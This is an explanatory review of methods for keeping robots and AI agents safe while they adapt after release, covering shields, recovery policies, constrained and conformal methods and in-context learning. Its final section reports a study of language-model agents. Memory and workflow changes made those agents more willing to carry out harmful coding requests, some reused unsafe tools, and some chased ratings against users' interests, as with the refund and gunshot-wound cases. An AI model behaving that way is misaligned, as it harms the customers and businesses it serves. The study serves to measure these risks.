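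The shield ran its full check between 7% and 29% of the time, depending on the robot and task, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run. Kwon and colleagues did not test the shield on a physical robot, and they warn of "false confidence" if developers trust the bound in conditions that the training data barely covered.

### Recovery policies

A robot that has started to tip may need a coordinated series of movements, which a guard that corrects one action at a time might not find. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) used simulation with domain randomization to train a separate recovery policy that returns a Unitree Go2 robot to stable standing from many different postures. A monitor switches control to this policy when the body's tilt approaches a set limit. The same recovery policy works across several tasks.

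Meanwhile, the main policy adapts through very small changes added to its original weights, which stay frozen. The table gives the average number of failures, such as falls and collisions, over four training runs.

| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining all weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Retraining all weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2.0 |

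The recovery policy prevented about half of the trotting failures and three-quarters of the jumping failures. Most of the remaining improvement came from keeping the weight changes small, so how often the recovery policy had to take over from the main policy mattered a lot in these tests. Daneshmand and colleagues say SLowRL had no failures in any run, but their figure for jumping contradicts this.

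SLowRL also cut adaptation time by an average of 46.5%, but this was measured on two transfers between simulators. On the real Go2, an hour of training raised the jumping reward from −19 to −7, compared with about −15 for retraining all the weights with safety measures.

A robot with a repertoire can fall back on behaviours it has already tested. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) had a simulated six-legged robot build a repertoire while staying inside a circle. The robot tried a new behaviour only if a learned model predicted that it would end inside the circle. If the robot left anyway, it stopped experimenting and chose the tested behaviour that should do most to bring it back.

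The robot spent an average of 1 step outside the circle per run, compared with 908 and about 1,040 for two methods without these precautions. The check on new behaviours accounted for most of this improvement, since the robot needed only 3.5 recovery steps per run. The test was forgiving because Lim and colleagues gave the robot the location of the danger zone, and a robot that has stepped over a line can walk back.

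### Handing control to a pessimistic prior

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) offers a more principled rule for when a fallback should take over. Its method, SOOPER, relies on a *pessimistic prior policy*, a cautious policy prepared before deployment. Developers first define a set of plausible dynamics, such as a simulator's predictions plus or minus the largest error they expect. The prior must stay within the cost budget under every model in that set. It can come from simulation or recorded data, and it may perform poorly at the task.

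Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far, C, to an estimate Q(s, a) of the cost still to come if the robot takes action a now and follows the prior for the rest of the episode. The new policy keeps control if

C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

where d is the cost budget and γᵗ discounts costs from step t onwards. Otherwise, the prior acts. The estimate Q is deliberately high because it includes a penalty of λσ for every future step, where σ is the model's uncertainty about that step and λ sets the degree of pessimism.

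This example ignores the discount and uses a budget of 10. If the cost so far is 4, the model predicts a further cost of 3 and the uncertainty penalty is 2, the total is 9, so the new policy may act. A few steps later, the cost so far is 4.5, the predicted further cost is 3.5 and the penalty is 3. The total is now 11, so the prior takes over. Without the penalty, the total would have been 8 and the new policy could have acted. If the estimate is right, every action that passes leaves enough of the budget for the prior to finish the episode.

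The new policy learns inside the agent's model of the world, where an episode ends as soon as the prior would take over. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from that point on, so it learns to stay in control when it can do better than the prior. Takeovers became rarer during training. A version without these early endings continued to incur high costs in two tasks.

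### The guarantee and its assumptions

SOOPER's theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected discounted cost of every episode stays within the budget, even early in learning. An individual run can still exceed the budget. The average shortfall from the best safe policy also shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

The proof makes several demands:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution, although the theory can cover some others.
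- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, and the developers know limits on how fast.
- The developers know a limit on the complexity of the dynamics, similar to the norm that causes trouble for SafeOpt.
- The model's uncertainty ranges contain the true dynamics throughout learning.
- The prior is safe under every plausible model.

Unlike the theory, the practical version uses the disagreement among several neural networks as σ and tunes λ. The theoretical λ would be very large, since two of its factors alone multiply to about 500 when γ is 0.99 and the state has 17 numbers.

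### SOOPER's results

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the prior. In all five, SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout training and performed at least as well as any competing method that also stayed within the budget. It also remained safe when the team added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1.

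They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER's reward was roughly twice the prior's, and the measured cost stayed within the budget. In a second experiment, the prior came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

This is good evidence that the method works on hardware, but the car returned to the start after every episode. The experiment scored each tyre collision based on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted very little. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets to future work.

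### When the guard is wrong or late

All these guards depend on predictions, and a shift can make the predictions wrong just when the robot needs them. The kerb example assumed that the robot could change speed instantly. A real robot needs room to stop, so a better barrier function is

B = distance to the road − v² / (2b),

where v is its speed towards the road and b is how quickly it can brake. At 1.5 m/s, a robot that brakes at 3 m/s² on dry ground needs 0.375 m to stop. If it is 1 m from the road, B is 0.625 and the filter reports no danger. On ice, where it might brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.25 m, and the true value of B is −1.25. The robot will slide 1.25 m into the road, and a fallback policy that starts braking now cannot prevent it.

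Experiments confirm that this problem occurs in practice. Xiao and colleagues tested filters on a simulated pendulum in wind. Filters built for one wind direction kept the pendulum safe only in some wind directions. The same was true of a filter that was trained on many directions but did not estimate the current one. SafeDPA, which did estimate it, had no violations. Daneshmand and colleagues report that a safe region learned only in simulation often fails to match real contact forces, and they used a hand-designed one instead.

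One option is to widen the range of conditions that the guard allows for. A filter that always assumes icy braking would limit the robot to 1 m/s at a distance of 1 m from the road, compared with about 2.4 m/s for the dry-ground filter. The robot would be slow near every road, even in summer. Similarly, in SOOPER, a higher λ kept costs within the budget more consistently, but a lower one gave better performance. The wider range may still not cover the actual shift. For the simulated humanoid, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior with friction varied by at most 0.05 in either direction, and ice can reduce friction by much more.

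Guards that learn avoid some of this caution. Real data raised SafeDPA's average safety rate from 0.50 to 0.88, and the function encoder can adjust its predictions within an episode. But the guard is out of date until new evidence arrives. If it needs 10 transitions to adjust and receives 10 a second, a robot walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 m in the meantime. Kwon and colleagues' error allowance has the same delay because it grows only after predictions have started to fail. Learning also takes data and computing time.

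Taking over earlier is the most direct way to address the timing problem. SOOPER checks whether the prior can still finish within the budget before it allows an action, whereas a tilt limit may trigger only when the robot is already falling. The drawback is that the agent spends more time under a cautious policy. How fast it learns also depends on the fallback. When Wendl and colleagues used a policy that only braked, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly than with a prior that could also do the task. If the prior fails on ice, handing over sooner may not help.

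Combining the replies therefore makes sense. The robot could assume poor grip when the weather or its sensors suggest ice, test its brakes at low speed well away from the road, and relax the limit once it has measured the grip. This adds a little time at the start of a delivery but avoids walking slowly all year.

### Adding safety rules during use

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance or a tilt angle. A robot arm that moves a cup of water over a laptop may follow a smooth, collision-free path and still ruin the laptop. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping a library of written safety rules for tabletop tasks and adding to it during use.

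A small model selects the rules that apply to the current task and scene, and a planner based on GPT-5.5 writes a sequence of actions. Another model, the inspector, checks the plan. If the plan fails, the inspector corrects the list of rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot asks a person for help. In one real-world example, the robot had to put a roll of tape on a shelf, and the safer plan first moved a pair of scissors out of the way.

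New rules enter the library only after a reviewer model approves the inspector's correction. The approved corrections also help retrain the inspector and the model that selects rules. The review reduces the risk of learning from a mistaken correction, but the reviewer and the planner are both GPT-5.5, so they may share blind spots. The published update adds rules and never deletes them, so a bad rule could stay in the library.

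The team tested the full system on five groups of ten scenes, updating it after each group. People judged the final plan both safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes, in group order. The last group did best, but with only ten scenes per group, the difference between 3 and 5 could easily be chance. The failures include incomplete plans as well as unsafe ones.

Choosing the right rules was the weakest step. In a separate test on 150 unfamiliar combinations of task and scene, the selection model found only 37% of the rules that applied, compared with 24% for a search based on similar meaning. The inspectors got 90% to 98% of their pass-or-fail decisions right on unfamiliar scenes, but the best of them produced an exactly right correction for only 67% of the bad plans it caught. Wu and colleagues note that the method does not replace collision avoidance or motion control, so the arm still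 needs a guard on its movements while it carries out an approved plan.

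## Updating the policy's weights during deployment

If every gait in a robot's repertoire performs badly, as SMERL's policies did under the largest force, choosing the best one hardly helps. To do better, the robot has to adjust a policy's *weights*, the numbers in its neural network that determine which action it produces.

Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, point out that preparation in simulation covers only the conditions developers can list in advance and model accurately. A robot might have stored gaits for ice, a heavy parcel and a weak motor, but none for all three together. As the robot slowly wears, the best gait can also drift away from every stored one.

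Developers can test every stored gait before release, but each weight update creates a policy that nobody has tested. It therefore makes sense to try the stored gaits first and update the weights only if none reaches the required minimum. Some agents can also adapt through their context and memory, without changing their weights.

### TEMPO: learning from an old critic

A simulator can calculate a reward at every step, but a robot on the street often receives none. Alfarra and colleagues' method, TEMPO, replaces the reward with predictions from a *critic*. Many training methods produce two networks, the policy and a critic, Q(o, a), which predicts the return from taking action a after observation o. Developers often discard the critic after training. TEMPO keeps it fixed and uses it to adjust the policy:

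1. Let the robot act as usual, and store up to 16,000 observations.
2. Every 128 steps, draw about 2,000 of them from memory.
3. Change the policy's weights slightly to raise the average of Q(o, π(o)) + λH(o, π(o)).
4. Continue with the updated policy.

H is the entropy of the critic's prediction, which is higher when the critic spreads its probability over many possible returns. The multiplier λ is 0.5. TEMPO also favours observations with low predicted returns, such as slips, in what it stores and draws. A simpler version, QMAX, has neither the entropy term nor the selective memory.

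The entropy term discourages the policy from relying on a few overconfident predictions, but it also pushes the policy toward actions whose outcomes the critic is unsure of. SafeAPT and SOOPER instead treat uncertainty as a reason for caution.

The table shows average rewards for a simulated Unitree Go2 with a 5 kg weight on its body. On flat ground with no weight, the same policy earned 25.6.

| Ground | No updates | QMAX | TEMPO |
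|---|---|---|---|
| Rough, 3 cm variation | 14.7 | 17.3 | 20.1 |
| Rough, 6 cm variation | 7.8 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Slippery, friction 0.15 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Slippery, friction 0.10 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

TEMPO did best in all four conditions, but on the most slippery floor the robot still earned less than a quarter of its normal reward. TEMPO also improved policies that already used domain randomization or RMA's adaptation module.

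On a real Go2 robot with weights attached to two of its legs, four minutes of updates raised the average score from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150. The score rose by between 2% and 15% for each of the five commands tested, with five three-second trials per command. The score measures only how closely the robot follows its commanded speed, so it is weak evidence about the risk of falling.

TEMPO has no safety limit, cost budget or fallback policy. If the critic was trained only on dry ground, it may assign a high value to long, fast strides on ice, and every update will then make the robot more likely to fall. Without a reward, the robot cannot directly detect the mistake. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may get worse if the critic is badly calibrated, and they call for testing and oversight.

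### TT-VLA: learning from estimated progress

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put banana on plate", and produces robot actions. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TT-VLA, which updates such a model while it carries out a task.

A second pretrained model watches the task and estimates its progress, p, from 0 to 1. The reward for each step is the change in progress,

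r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}.

TT-VLA's reward is the change in estimated progress, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 gives a reward of 0.05, and a subsequent fall to 0.38 gives −0.07. Every eight steps, TT-VLA updates the policy to make actions that increased progress more likely and actions that reduced it less likely. It ignores later rewards when evaluating an action, because a single attempt provides too little data to learn a reliable critic.

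Liu and colleagues tested four models on 15 kinds of unfamiliar simulated task, with 240 trials for each. TT-VLA raised the success rate in 56 of the 60 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other four. Most gains were small. For example, OpenVLA improved from 36.3% to 42.9% when the object moved during the task, and from 54.9% to 57.1% with unfamiliar tables. A two-point gain in 240 trials could easily be chance, but the consistency across models suggests a real effect. A real robot arm also improved on nine tasks, though each had only ten trials.

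TT-VLA has two protections against bad updates. It stops encouraging further change in an action's probability once that probability has moved by 20% from its earlier value. It also reloads the original model at the start of every episode, so a bad update cannot carry over to the next task.

Neither of these protections measures harm. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the plate may earn the same reward as one that avoids it. Because the reward counts only immediate progress, the updates may even discourage the robot from backing away from a hazard. Liu and colleagues recommend human oversight, limits on actions and rules for stopping, but leave these to whoever deploys the robot.

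### How updates erase safe behaviour

The weights that control how a robot walks on ice also control how it behaves near a kerb. An update that improves one behaviour can therefore damage the other, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The damage may not show until the robot next reaches a kerb.

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained a policy on one layout of Frozen Lake, a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice, and then retrained it on another. The retrained policy still chose a safe move in 88% of the old layout's dangerous squares, where at least one move could lead into a hole, but only 10% of its trips across that layout were safe. One bad choice on the usual route can make nearly every trip unsafe, so a high average over states can conceal a serious loss of safety.

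Forgetting does not always happen. After TEMPO adapted to increasingly severe shifts, its policy immediately earned its original return on flat ground. However, this test measured return, not safety.

Developers can reduce forgetting by keeping the new policy close to the old one, but this may also prevent useful changes. In a simulation with a 4 kg weight on the robot's leg, Alfarra and colleagues added a penalty to QMAX for departing from the original policy. As they strengthened the penalty, the return fell from 16.8 to 15.6.

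### Safe Continual Domain Adaptation

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, penalize changes more heavily when they affect important weights. Their method, SCDA, first trains a policy in simulation under widely varied conditions. It then measures how strongly each weight affects the probabilities of the policy's actions. On the real robot, training minimizes

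task and safety loss + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²,

where θ_i⁰ is the original value of weight i, θ_i is its new value and F_i is its importance. With λ = 1, changing a weight of importance 10 by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss. The same change to a weight of importance 0.1 adds only 0.0005. This kind of penalty is called *elastic weight consolidation*.

The task and safety part depends on a measured cost. Updates only reduce cost when it is well above its limit, and only raise reward when it is well below. Near the limit, they do both, with the conflicting parts of the two updates removed.

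Josifovski and colleagues tested this on a real Kuka arm that had to reach four targets without turning its joints too far. The arm adapted to one target at a time, with 100 episodes for each. They also tested versions without the weight penalty, the safety cost or both:

- Without the safety cost, the arm learned to move faster, overshot its targets and hit the joint limits. It did not recover, with or without the weight penalty.
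- With the safety cost alone, the arm adapted quickly to the current target but did worse on the others.
- With both, it improved on the current target and kept most of its general ability. Only this version improved the combined score for reward and safety across all the targets.

The weight penalty therefore preserves old behaviour whether or not it is safe. This can make unsafe behaviour slower to remove. SCDA, for example, took longer to become safe when the original policy performed badly.

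In a second task, the arm had to grasp a box without colliding with its stand. SCDA raised the success rate on the real arm from 20% to 60% and reduced the average cost to zero, but these figures come from only five training runs.

SCDA offers no formal guarantee. It learns about danger partly by reaching the joint limits, which stop the arm and end the episode. This is acceptable for an arm with reliable stops, but a delivery robot on a busy pavement has no equivalent. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that real conditions fall within the simulated range, and their method cannot detect when conditions fall outside it.

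### SafeAdapt: a certified set of weights

SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues' method, replaces the penalty with a hard boundary around the weights:

1. List every state of the original task in which some action could lead directly to harm, and the safe actions in each.
2. Find a range around each original weight such that the policy chooses a safe action in every listed state, whatever combination of weights within those ranges it has.
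3. Train on the new task. After each update, move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

There are far too many combinations of weights to test separately. SafeAdapt instead calculates a lower bound on the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions anywhere inside the ranges. It makes the ranges as large as it can while keeping this bound above

M / (1 + M),

where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. For example, if a square has three safe moves and one unsafe move, the threshold is 3/4. If the safe moves have a total probability above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4. The unsafe move has a probability below 1/4, so the most likely move must be safe.

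The theorem guarantees that, after every update, the policy chooses a safe action in every listed state of the original task. It requires a finite number of states and actions, at least one safe action in every listed state, and an original policy that already passes the test. The agent must also always take its most likely action, since sampling could still produce an unsafe one.

The table shows the average results in Frozen Lake over ten runs.

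| Retraining method | Dangerous squares handled safely, old layout | Safe trips, old layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SafeAdapt kept the old layout safe without reducing success in the new one. The softer penalty left 40% of trips unsafe, because a strong enough reward can outweigh it. In a second grid world, where the agent had to avoid poisoned apples, every method kept the actual trips safe, but the two methods other than SafeAdapt made unsafe choices in 7% of dangerous states. SafeAdapt's performance on the new task dropped modestly on a larger 8 × 8 Frozen Lake grid.

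The certificate covers only the original task. Its list contains only the holes in the old layout, so the method does not stop the agent from falling into new holes while it learns where they are. A delivery robot certified not to step off the kerb on its old route could still fall the first time it tries an updated gait on ice.

Restricting the weights can also prevent useful changes. In both grid worlds, the policy's input distinguished the old layout from the new one, so the policy could act differently in each. A robot that can't tell ice from dry pavement must act the same way on both, so a certificate for dry pavement would also restrict it on ice. Anisimov and colleagues note that the certified set may not contain a policy that succeeds at the new task.

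### Conformal Policy Control: limiting departure from a trusted policy

A robot also needs a limit on the risk of its new policy in current conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) sets this limit using a trusted policy, π₀. The new policy, π₁, can come from any training method. The user chooses the tolerated risk, α, and the method calculates how far the robot may depart from π₀ towards π₁.

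Each action has a loss between 0 and a known maximum, B. If the loss is 1 for a slip and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the chance of a slip. The robot follows a combined policy, in which the probability of action a in situation x is proportional to

min( π₁(a | x), β π₀(a | x) ).

The number β caps how much more likely an action can become than it was under the trusted policy, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. The combined policy is the trusted policy when β is small enough and the new policy when β is large.

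The method chooses β using actions and losses recorded under the trusted policy. The robot cannot tell in advance which actions will cause harm, but it can compute how likely each policy is to take them. It can therefore estimate the combined policy's risk by giving more weight to recorded actions that the combined policy would take more often than the trusted policy would.

It would be tempting to estimate the risk for many values of β and pick the largest that looks safe. But this favours values whose risk the data happen to underestimate. Conformal Policy Control works upwards from the safest value instead:

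1. Start with the smallest β, which gives the trusted policy.
2. Give each recorded action a weight w_i, its probability under the combined policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.
3. Add an imaginary result with the worst possible loss, B, and the largest weight that any action could have, w_max.
4. Estimate the risk as (Σ w_i l_i + w_max B) / (Σ w_i + w_max), where l_i is the loss from action i.
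5. If the estimate is at most α, try the next larger β. Otherwise stop and use the last β that passed.

### An illustrative calibration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot picks a gait for each icy stretch of pavement. The trusted policy picks short steps 80% of the time and normal walking 20%. The new policy swaps these percentages. In 100 recorded stretches under the trusted policy, the robot slipped on 2 of the 80 it crossed with short steps and 4 of the 20 it crossed with normal walking. The user tolerates a 10% risk of slipping.

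| β | Share of normal walking | Weight of each short-step result | Weight of each normal-walking result | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.83 | 1.67 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.63 | 2.50 | 13.4% |

At β = 0.5, for example, the weighted slips are 2 × 0.83 + 4 × 1.67 = 8.33. The imaginary slip has a weight of 1.67, which raises the weighted slips to 10. Dividing this by the total weight, 101.67, gives an estimate of 9.8%. Without the imaginary slip, the estimate would be 8.3%.

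The search stops at β = 1 and returns 0.5, so the robot walks normally on a third of icy stretches. Under the new policy alone, the estimated risk would be about 20%.

In practice, the robot can draw a gait from the new policy and either accept it or reject it and draw again. Here it would accept every proposal of short steps and one in eight proposals of normal walking. If the user later chooses a different α, the robot has to recalculate β but doesn't have to retrain either policy.

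### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theorem limits the expected loss of the combined policy to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, relative to its size, if a different result replaced one in the calibration data. With α at 10%, B at 1 and ε at 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The tolerated risk is therefore an exact limit only if β does not depend on any single result.

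In the example, the choice of β is quite sensitive to the data. If the robot had slipped during one more stretch of normal walking, the estimate at β = 0.5 would have been 11.5%, and the search would have returned 0.25. More data and a finer series of β values would make the choice more stable.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The trusted policy's true risk is no higher than α.
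- The robot can calculate the probability that each policy gives to an action, and neither policy rules out an action that the other might take.
- At least the smallest β passes the test. If it does not, the method keeps the trusted policy.
- The mix of situations stays the same, and so does the harm that each action causes in them.
- The weights are exact. After several updates, exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. They also estimate w_max from samples.

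The limit applies to the average over situations and possible sets of calibration data. A robot could stay within it on average and still slip far more often on one steep street.

The imaginary result also makes the method need many results to control rare harms. When n results have equal weight, the imaginary one adds B/(n + 1) to the estimated risk. If B is 1 and the tolerated risk is 1 in 1,000, even the trusted policy needs at least 999 harmless results to pass. The method is therefore better suited to limiting slips and jolted parcels than serious injuries.

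### Results in question answering and biomolecular design

The question-answering experiment tested a related method from the same work and did not change a policy. Another model first split medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo into separate claims. The system then removed claims whose confidence score fell below a threshold, to limit the share of remaining claims that were false.

Raising the threshold does not always reduce the share of false claims, because it may remove more true claims than false ones. Standard conformal risk control assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss. The new method avoids this assumption by starting at the strictest threshold and loosening it until the estimated risk is too high. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the two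 comparison methods, and often many more.

The biomolecular experiment did test policy control. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic function scored them and marked some as infeasible. The function imitated the structure of biomolecular design, but the team made no molecules. After each round, the team trained the model further on the results and used Conformal Policy Control to limit how far it departed from the original.

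Without this control, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon became infeasible. With it, the team could use α to set the infeasible share while the scores still improved. Limits above 60% led to slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. Such a high limit is reasonable when a failure wastes only a test, but a 60% chance of failure would be unacceptable for a robot.

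Prinster and colleagues also used the method to choose training examples for models of a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target while the models' prediction errors fell. In some cases, the errors were lower than without the constraint.

### What each method needs and when its protection lapses

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | When its protection lapses |
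|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | A critic that is still informative after the shift | Nothing about safety | It has no safety protection to lose |
| TT-VLA | A model that estimates progress | Nothing about safety, though it limits updates and discards them after each episode | When a single episode is enough to cause harm |
| SCDA | The importance of each weight, and a measured safety cost | No formal guarantee | When conditions leave the simulated range |
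| SafeAdapt | A full list of dangerous states and actions in the original task, and a safe original policy | Safe choices in the original task after every update | When the original task gains a hazard missing from the list |
| Conformal Policy Control | A trusted policy, its recorded results, and both policies' action probabilities | Average risk close to the tolerated level | When situations change, or an action becomes more harmful |

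SLowRL, which combined small weight changes with a recovery policy, also reduced failures without a formal guarantee.

Conformal Policy Control comes closest to limiting harm in new conditions, but only if the calibration data come from those conditions. Suppose the ice in the example gets worse, so that the robot slips in 5% of stretches with short steps and 60% of those with normal walking. The combined policy's risk rises from about 8% to 23%, and the trusted policy's rises to 16%. Both exceed the tolerated 10%, but β stays at 0.5 until someone recalibrates it, so a separate monitor is essential. Even after recalibration, the robot needs a more cautious trusted policy, because the old one's risk is above the limit.

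Combining the methods is also difficult. SafeAdapt can restrict updates from any gradient-based training method, but it needs a finite set of states, whereas TEMPO's robot policy takes 49 continuous measurements as input. TEMPO's policy also always gives the same action for the same observation, so it does not provide the probabilities that Conformal Policy Control requires. TT-VLA's models do provide them, so an updated model could perhaps serve as the new policy and the original as the trusted one, but this would still require recording harm as well as progress.

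## Adapting through context and memory

An agent can also change its behaviour without changing its weights if its policy takes a record of past events as an input. A delivery robot that slipped at the last corner can take the next one differently because the record now includes the slip. This avoids the risk that a weight update will erase an old skill, but the new behaviour may still be unsafe. Developers cannot test every possible record in advance, just as they cannot test every possible set of weights.

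### Learning from earlier episodes

In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the policy π(a | s, H) chooses an action from the current state s and the context H, which holds the states, actions and rewards from earlier episodes and the current one. Developers train the network on many tasks so that it learns to use this history to improve.

One way to do this, algorithm distillation, trains the network to imitate the logs of an ordinary learning algorithm, from its unskilled first episodes to its skilled last ones. Reinforcement pretraining instead rewards the network for its total return over a series of episodes in the same task, so exploring early can increase the reward by improving later episodes. Researchers suspect that the trained network carries out something like a learning algorithm each time it processes its record.

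### SCARED: a cost limit on every episode

SCARED, Moeini and colleagues' method, adds safety costs to the record and uses reinforcement pretraining. Over K test episodes, its objective is to

maximize E[ G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K ] subject to E[ C_k ] ≤ δ for every k from 1 to K,

where G_k is the return of episode k, C_k is its total cost and δ is the cost budget. This is a constrained Markov decision process with a separate constraint for each episode.

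The standard penalty method would give each constraint its own multiplier. Developers would then have to fix the number of episodes before training, and the multipliers for later episodes would receive fewer updates whenever training runs were shorter, which makes training unstable. A single ordinary multiplier has a different problem, because it keeps penalizing episodes that are already within the budget. SCARED therefore uses one multiplier, λ, but counts only overspending. The policy maximizes

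E[ G₁ + … + G_K ] − λ × Σ max(0, E[C_k] − δ),

and after each improvement of the policy, λ changes according to the worst episode:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × the largest value of E[C_k] − δ),

where η is a small step size.

For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the expected costs of three episodes are 14, 9 and 6. Only the first episode exceeds the budget, by 4, so the penalty is 2 when λ is 0.5. If unused budget counted too, the differences of +4, −1 and −4 would add up to −1, and the total would no longer show the overspending. The multiplier λ keeps rising until no episode has an expected cost above the budget.

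Moeini and colleagues prove that if an update leaves both the policy and λ unchanged, the policy is an optimal solution of the constrained problem. They do not prove that training reaches such a point. Because training can apply the updates only to training tasks, the theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget on a new task.

The policy also takes the remaining budget as input. This budget starts at δ and falls with each cost, so an agent that has used 7 of its 10 units receives 3. Each training task uses a new random budget, which lets an operator choose the budget after release without retraining. However, SCARED does not block actions when the remaining budget reaches zero, whereas SOOPER switches to a cautious policy before the budget runs out.

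### SCARED's tests

In the SafeDarkRoom benchmark, an agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid that has, for example, 25 obstacles. It knows its own position but cannot see the obstacles or the goal. Stepping on an obstacle carries a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent has 50 episodes of up to 30 steps to learn the layout. SafeDarkMujoco sets a similar problem for two simulated robots that move continuously, and SafeVelocity gives two simulated runners target speeds that were absent from training.

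In the first two benchmarks, obstacles and goals cluster near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in testing, so the agent can't succeed just by blending routes to familiar goals on either side of a new one. Moeini and colleagues prove that training and test layouts stop overlapping as the clustering becomes infinitely strong, but their experiments used moderate clustering. By their formula, a corner cell has about 1/17 of the centre cell's weight in training, so the agent occasionally trained with obstacles near the edges.

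SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in every environment. The team compared it with two safe meta-learning methods, MAML with a cost penalty and SafeMeta, which train a policy to adapt to a new task through a few weight updates. MAML did not adapt both safely and successfully. SafeMeta earned higher returns in the speed tasks but did not reduce its violations. Neither method carries a record from one episode to the next, so the comparison mostly shows how useful that record is when hazards are invisible. It is weaker evidence against weight updates in general.

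SCARED also responded to the budget, achieving higher returns when the budget was larger. Its highest episode cost followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. The two meta-learning methods behaved the same whatever their budget.

The limit applies to expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed it. The agent discovers an obstacle by stepping on it. A budget of 10 allows an average of 500 collisions over 50 episodes, which might be acceptable if collisions scuff a bumper but not if they cause injuries. The agent must also keep receiving a cost signal after release.

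### Language-model agents that change after release

A language-model agent works similarly, but its record is text. Suppose the delivery company uses one to answer customers, issue refunds and order spare parts. After each task, the agent might save a note about what worked, and its software adds relevant notes to the prompt when a similar task comes up. The agent might also save programs to reuse.

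*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such changes make agents less safe. It defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended harm and examines four routes by which it can occur.

| Route | What the agent changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its weights, for example by training on tasks it generates | Every model trained on self-generated data became less safe |
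| Memory | Its stored strategies and past results | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | The programs it writes or downloads for reuse | 65.5% of test cases ended unsafely, on average |
| Workflow | The order in which it calls its models and combines their answers | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The memory result comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and summarized the strategies that had worked. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for harmful code, with those strategies in its prompt. The share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell by more, because in about a quarter of cases the agent no longer refused but did not succeed either. The result is still striking because the strategies came from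 legitimate work and the weights never changed.

To test how agents reuse tools, the team ran eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent writes a program to unpack an archive, then reuses it on an archive that may contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. Depending on the model, 56% to 76% of cases ended unsafely. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's code. When the team hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of these projects. When told to check for safety first, the same model refused 69.0%.

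The workflow agent searched for the arrangement of model calls that solved the most coding problems. The best arrangement generated three answers and combined them. The combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was sometimes the most harmful one.

### Learning to please a score

An agent that remembers its ratings may start to pursue high ratings at the customer's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. The seven models tested acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average when given the histories, and in none without them.

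The researchers designed these histories to be misleading, so the figure measures how readily agents follow a bad record, not how often such records arise. A misleading record did arise in a separate simulation of a customer-service agent. The agent's behaviour stayed stable for many rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. In the preceding ten rounds, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The team tested only ten requests at a time, but the case suggests that one misleading success can change an agent too quickly for occasional audits to catch.

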